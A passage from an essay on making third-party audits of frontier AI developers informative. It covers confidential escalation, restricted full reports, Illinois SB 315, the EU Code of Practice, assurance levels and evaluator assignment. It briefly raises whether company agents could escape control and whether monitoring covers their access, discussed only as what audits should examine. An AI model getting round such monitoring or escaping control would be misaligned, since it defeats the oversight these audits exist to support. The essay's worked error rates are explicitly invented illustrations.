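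The public would normally not know about an escalation. An evaluator could publish the number of concerns it had taken to the board and the number still open without revealing any secrets. Readers would learn a good deal from a report that listed "two concerns, both unresolved after four months."

Escalation also helps an evaluator that fears losing access and may otherwise see no choice except to accuse the company publicly or stay silent. If the contract requires certain kinds of findings to go to the board, the evaluator can send them there without seeming to have turned against the company.

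### Showing the full report to a few people

A company could also routinely give the full report to a restricted audience, before anything has gone wrong. Brundage and colleagues recommend roughly this for AI audits. The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, could get the whole report, while the public got a summarised or redacted version.

The proposed subpoena of METR's full report would also answer McCandlish's roadmap argument, but this wouldn't need Congress. A specialist in chip supply, for example, could check METR's analysis of bottlenecks under a confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material on site to only some members of a team, or using AI to summarise or analyse information that is too sensitive to share directly.

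Government institutes are obvious candidates for this audience. METR already works with the AI Security Institute and provides technical assistance to the European AI Office. But governments may want their national companies to beat foreign competitors, or may be customers for the models, so an official who reads an alarming report may keep quiet about it for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Academics with security clearances would bring more varied views, as long as the company didn't choose them.

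The public would see the same redacted report, with a short statement from people who had read everything. The statement's value depends on what those people did. Suppose evaluators get one hard question in five wrong. A second reader who studies the underlying data spots half of these mistakes and wrongly objects to one sound conclusion in ten. Out of 100 conclusions, the second reader would endorse 72 of the 80 sound ones and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. An endorsed conclusion would then be wrong about 12% of the time (10 in 82), compared with 20% before the review.

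Now suppose the second reader sees only the finished report and spots one mistake in five. The endorsements would cover 16 wrong conclusions and the same 72 sound ones, so about 18% of endorsed conclusions would be wrong, which is barely an improvement. These rates are invented, but they show why a committee that spends an afternoon with the full report would add much less than a sceptical researcher who can ask for data and make a separate estimate.

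More readers also mean more chances of a leak. Charnock and colleagues note that documents such as incident reports and unredacted reports may become subject to compelled disclosure once a company shares them. A company's lawyers could reasonably ask for protection against this before the company agrees.

### Audits required by law

A company can refuse any of these terms while they remain voluntary. Some laws and codes have begun to require outside scrutiny, but the provisions that Charnock and colleagues quote mainly address whether that scrutiny takes place.

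Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. It also requires them to hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance" with that section of the law, so a company could no longer avoid outside scrutiny by declining to be evaluated.

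But a compliance audit has a narrower scope than METR's reports. An auditor could find that a company had published its framework and met its other duties, yet form no view on whether the company's agents could escape its control. The public would see the framework but not necessarily the evidence behind the audit, because the audit duty, as quoted, only requires a company to have the audit done.

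Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit, in an appendix to its safety and security chapter, to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". These evaluations test the model itself, so they come closer than a compliance audit to showing whether the model is dangerous, though they could still miss problems in the monitoring around it. The commitment covers who does the testing, so a right for evaluators to publish what they find would have to come from elsewhere.

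Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can support. The levels offer a way to make legally required audits more informative without publishing secrets. At higher levels, auditors rely less on what the company tells them and examine the whole organisation, while at lower levels they can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system.

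The authors described AAL-1, the lowest level, as the most advanced practice as of January 2026 and recommended it as a baseline. They proposed AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It requires more non-public information, less reliance on company statements and a broader view of the company's risks. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out materially significant deception by the company.

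When an evaluator says that a company's redactions hide nothing important, readers still don't know whether it verified the hidden facts or took the company's word for them. A label of this kind would show which it did. METR's November assessment had some features of AAL-2, including broad access to internal data, but it depended on figures that Anthropic supplied and on two Anthropic researchers who helped with the analysis. It was clearly far below the top level, and a one-line label would have made that plain to readers.

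Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to state the assumptions they depend on, and to lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. A finding that agents are safe under the current monitoring would expire if the company gave the agents access that the monitoring didn't cover. But the public would need to be told that the finding had expired, and the company would usually be the first to know.

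To keep auditors honest, the paper proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees American accounting firms. It would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. If it could also inspect auditors' confidential files, readers would have some protection against careless work on evidence they can't see. The authors worry that auditing could otherwise become a box-ticking exercise, a real danger once companies are required to buy audits.

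Anthropic has proposed legal requirements for AI developers. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the developers covered would have to publish a safety framework, system cards for high-risk models, and a risk report at least every six months. They would have to report serious security incidents to a government agency within 15 days. Each would also have to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to the developer.

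*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation in November. Zvi reports that Amodei presented the five main elements as a minimum and opposed broad preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws. Broad preemption could remove the audit duty in Illinois before anyone had learned much from it.

The most useful part of Anthropic's proposal may be a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, which Anthropic intends to stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator. In Gujarat, random assignment was one of several changes that together made auditors far more truthful. An assigned evaluator would have less reason to please the company, but the company could still remove the evaluator's evidence unless a contract or law limited redactions.
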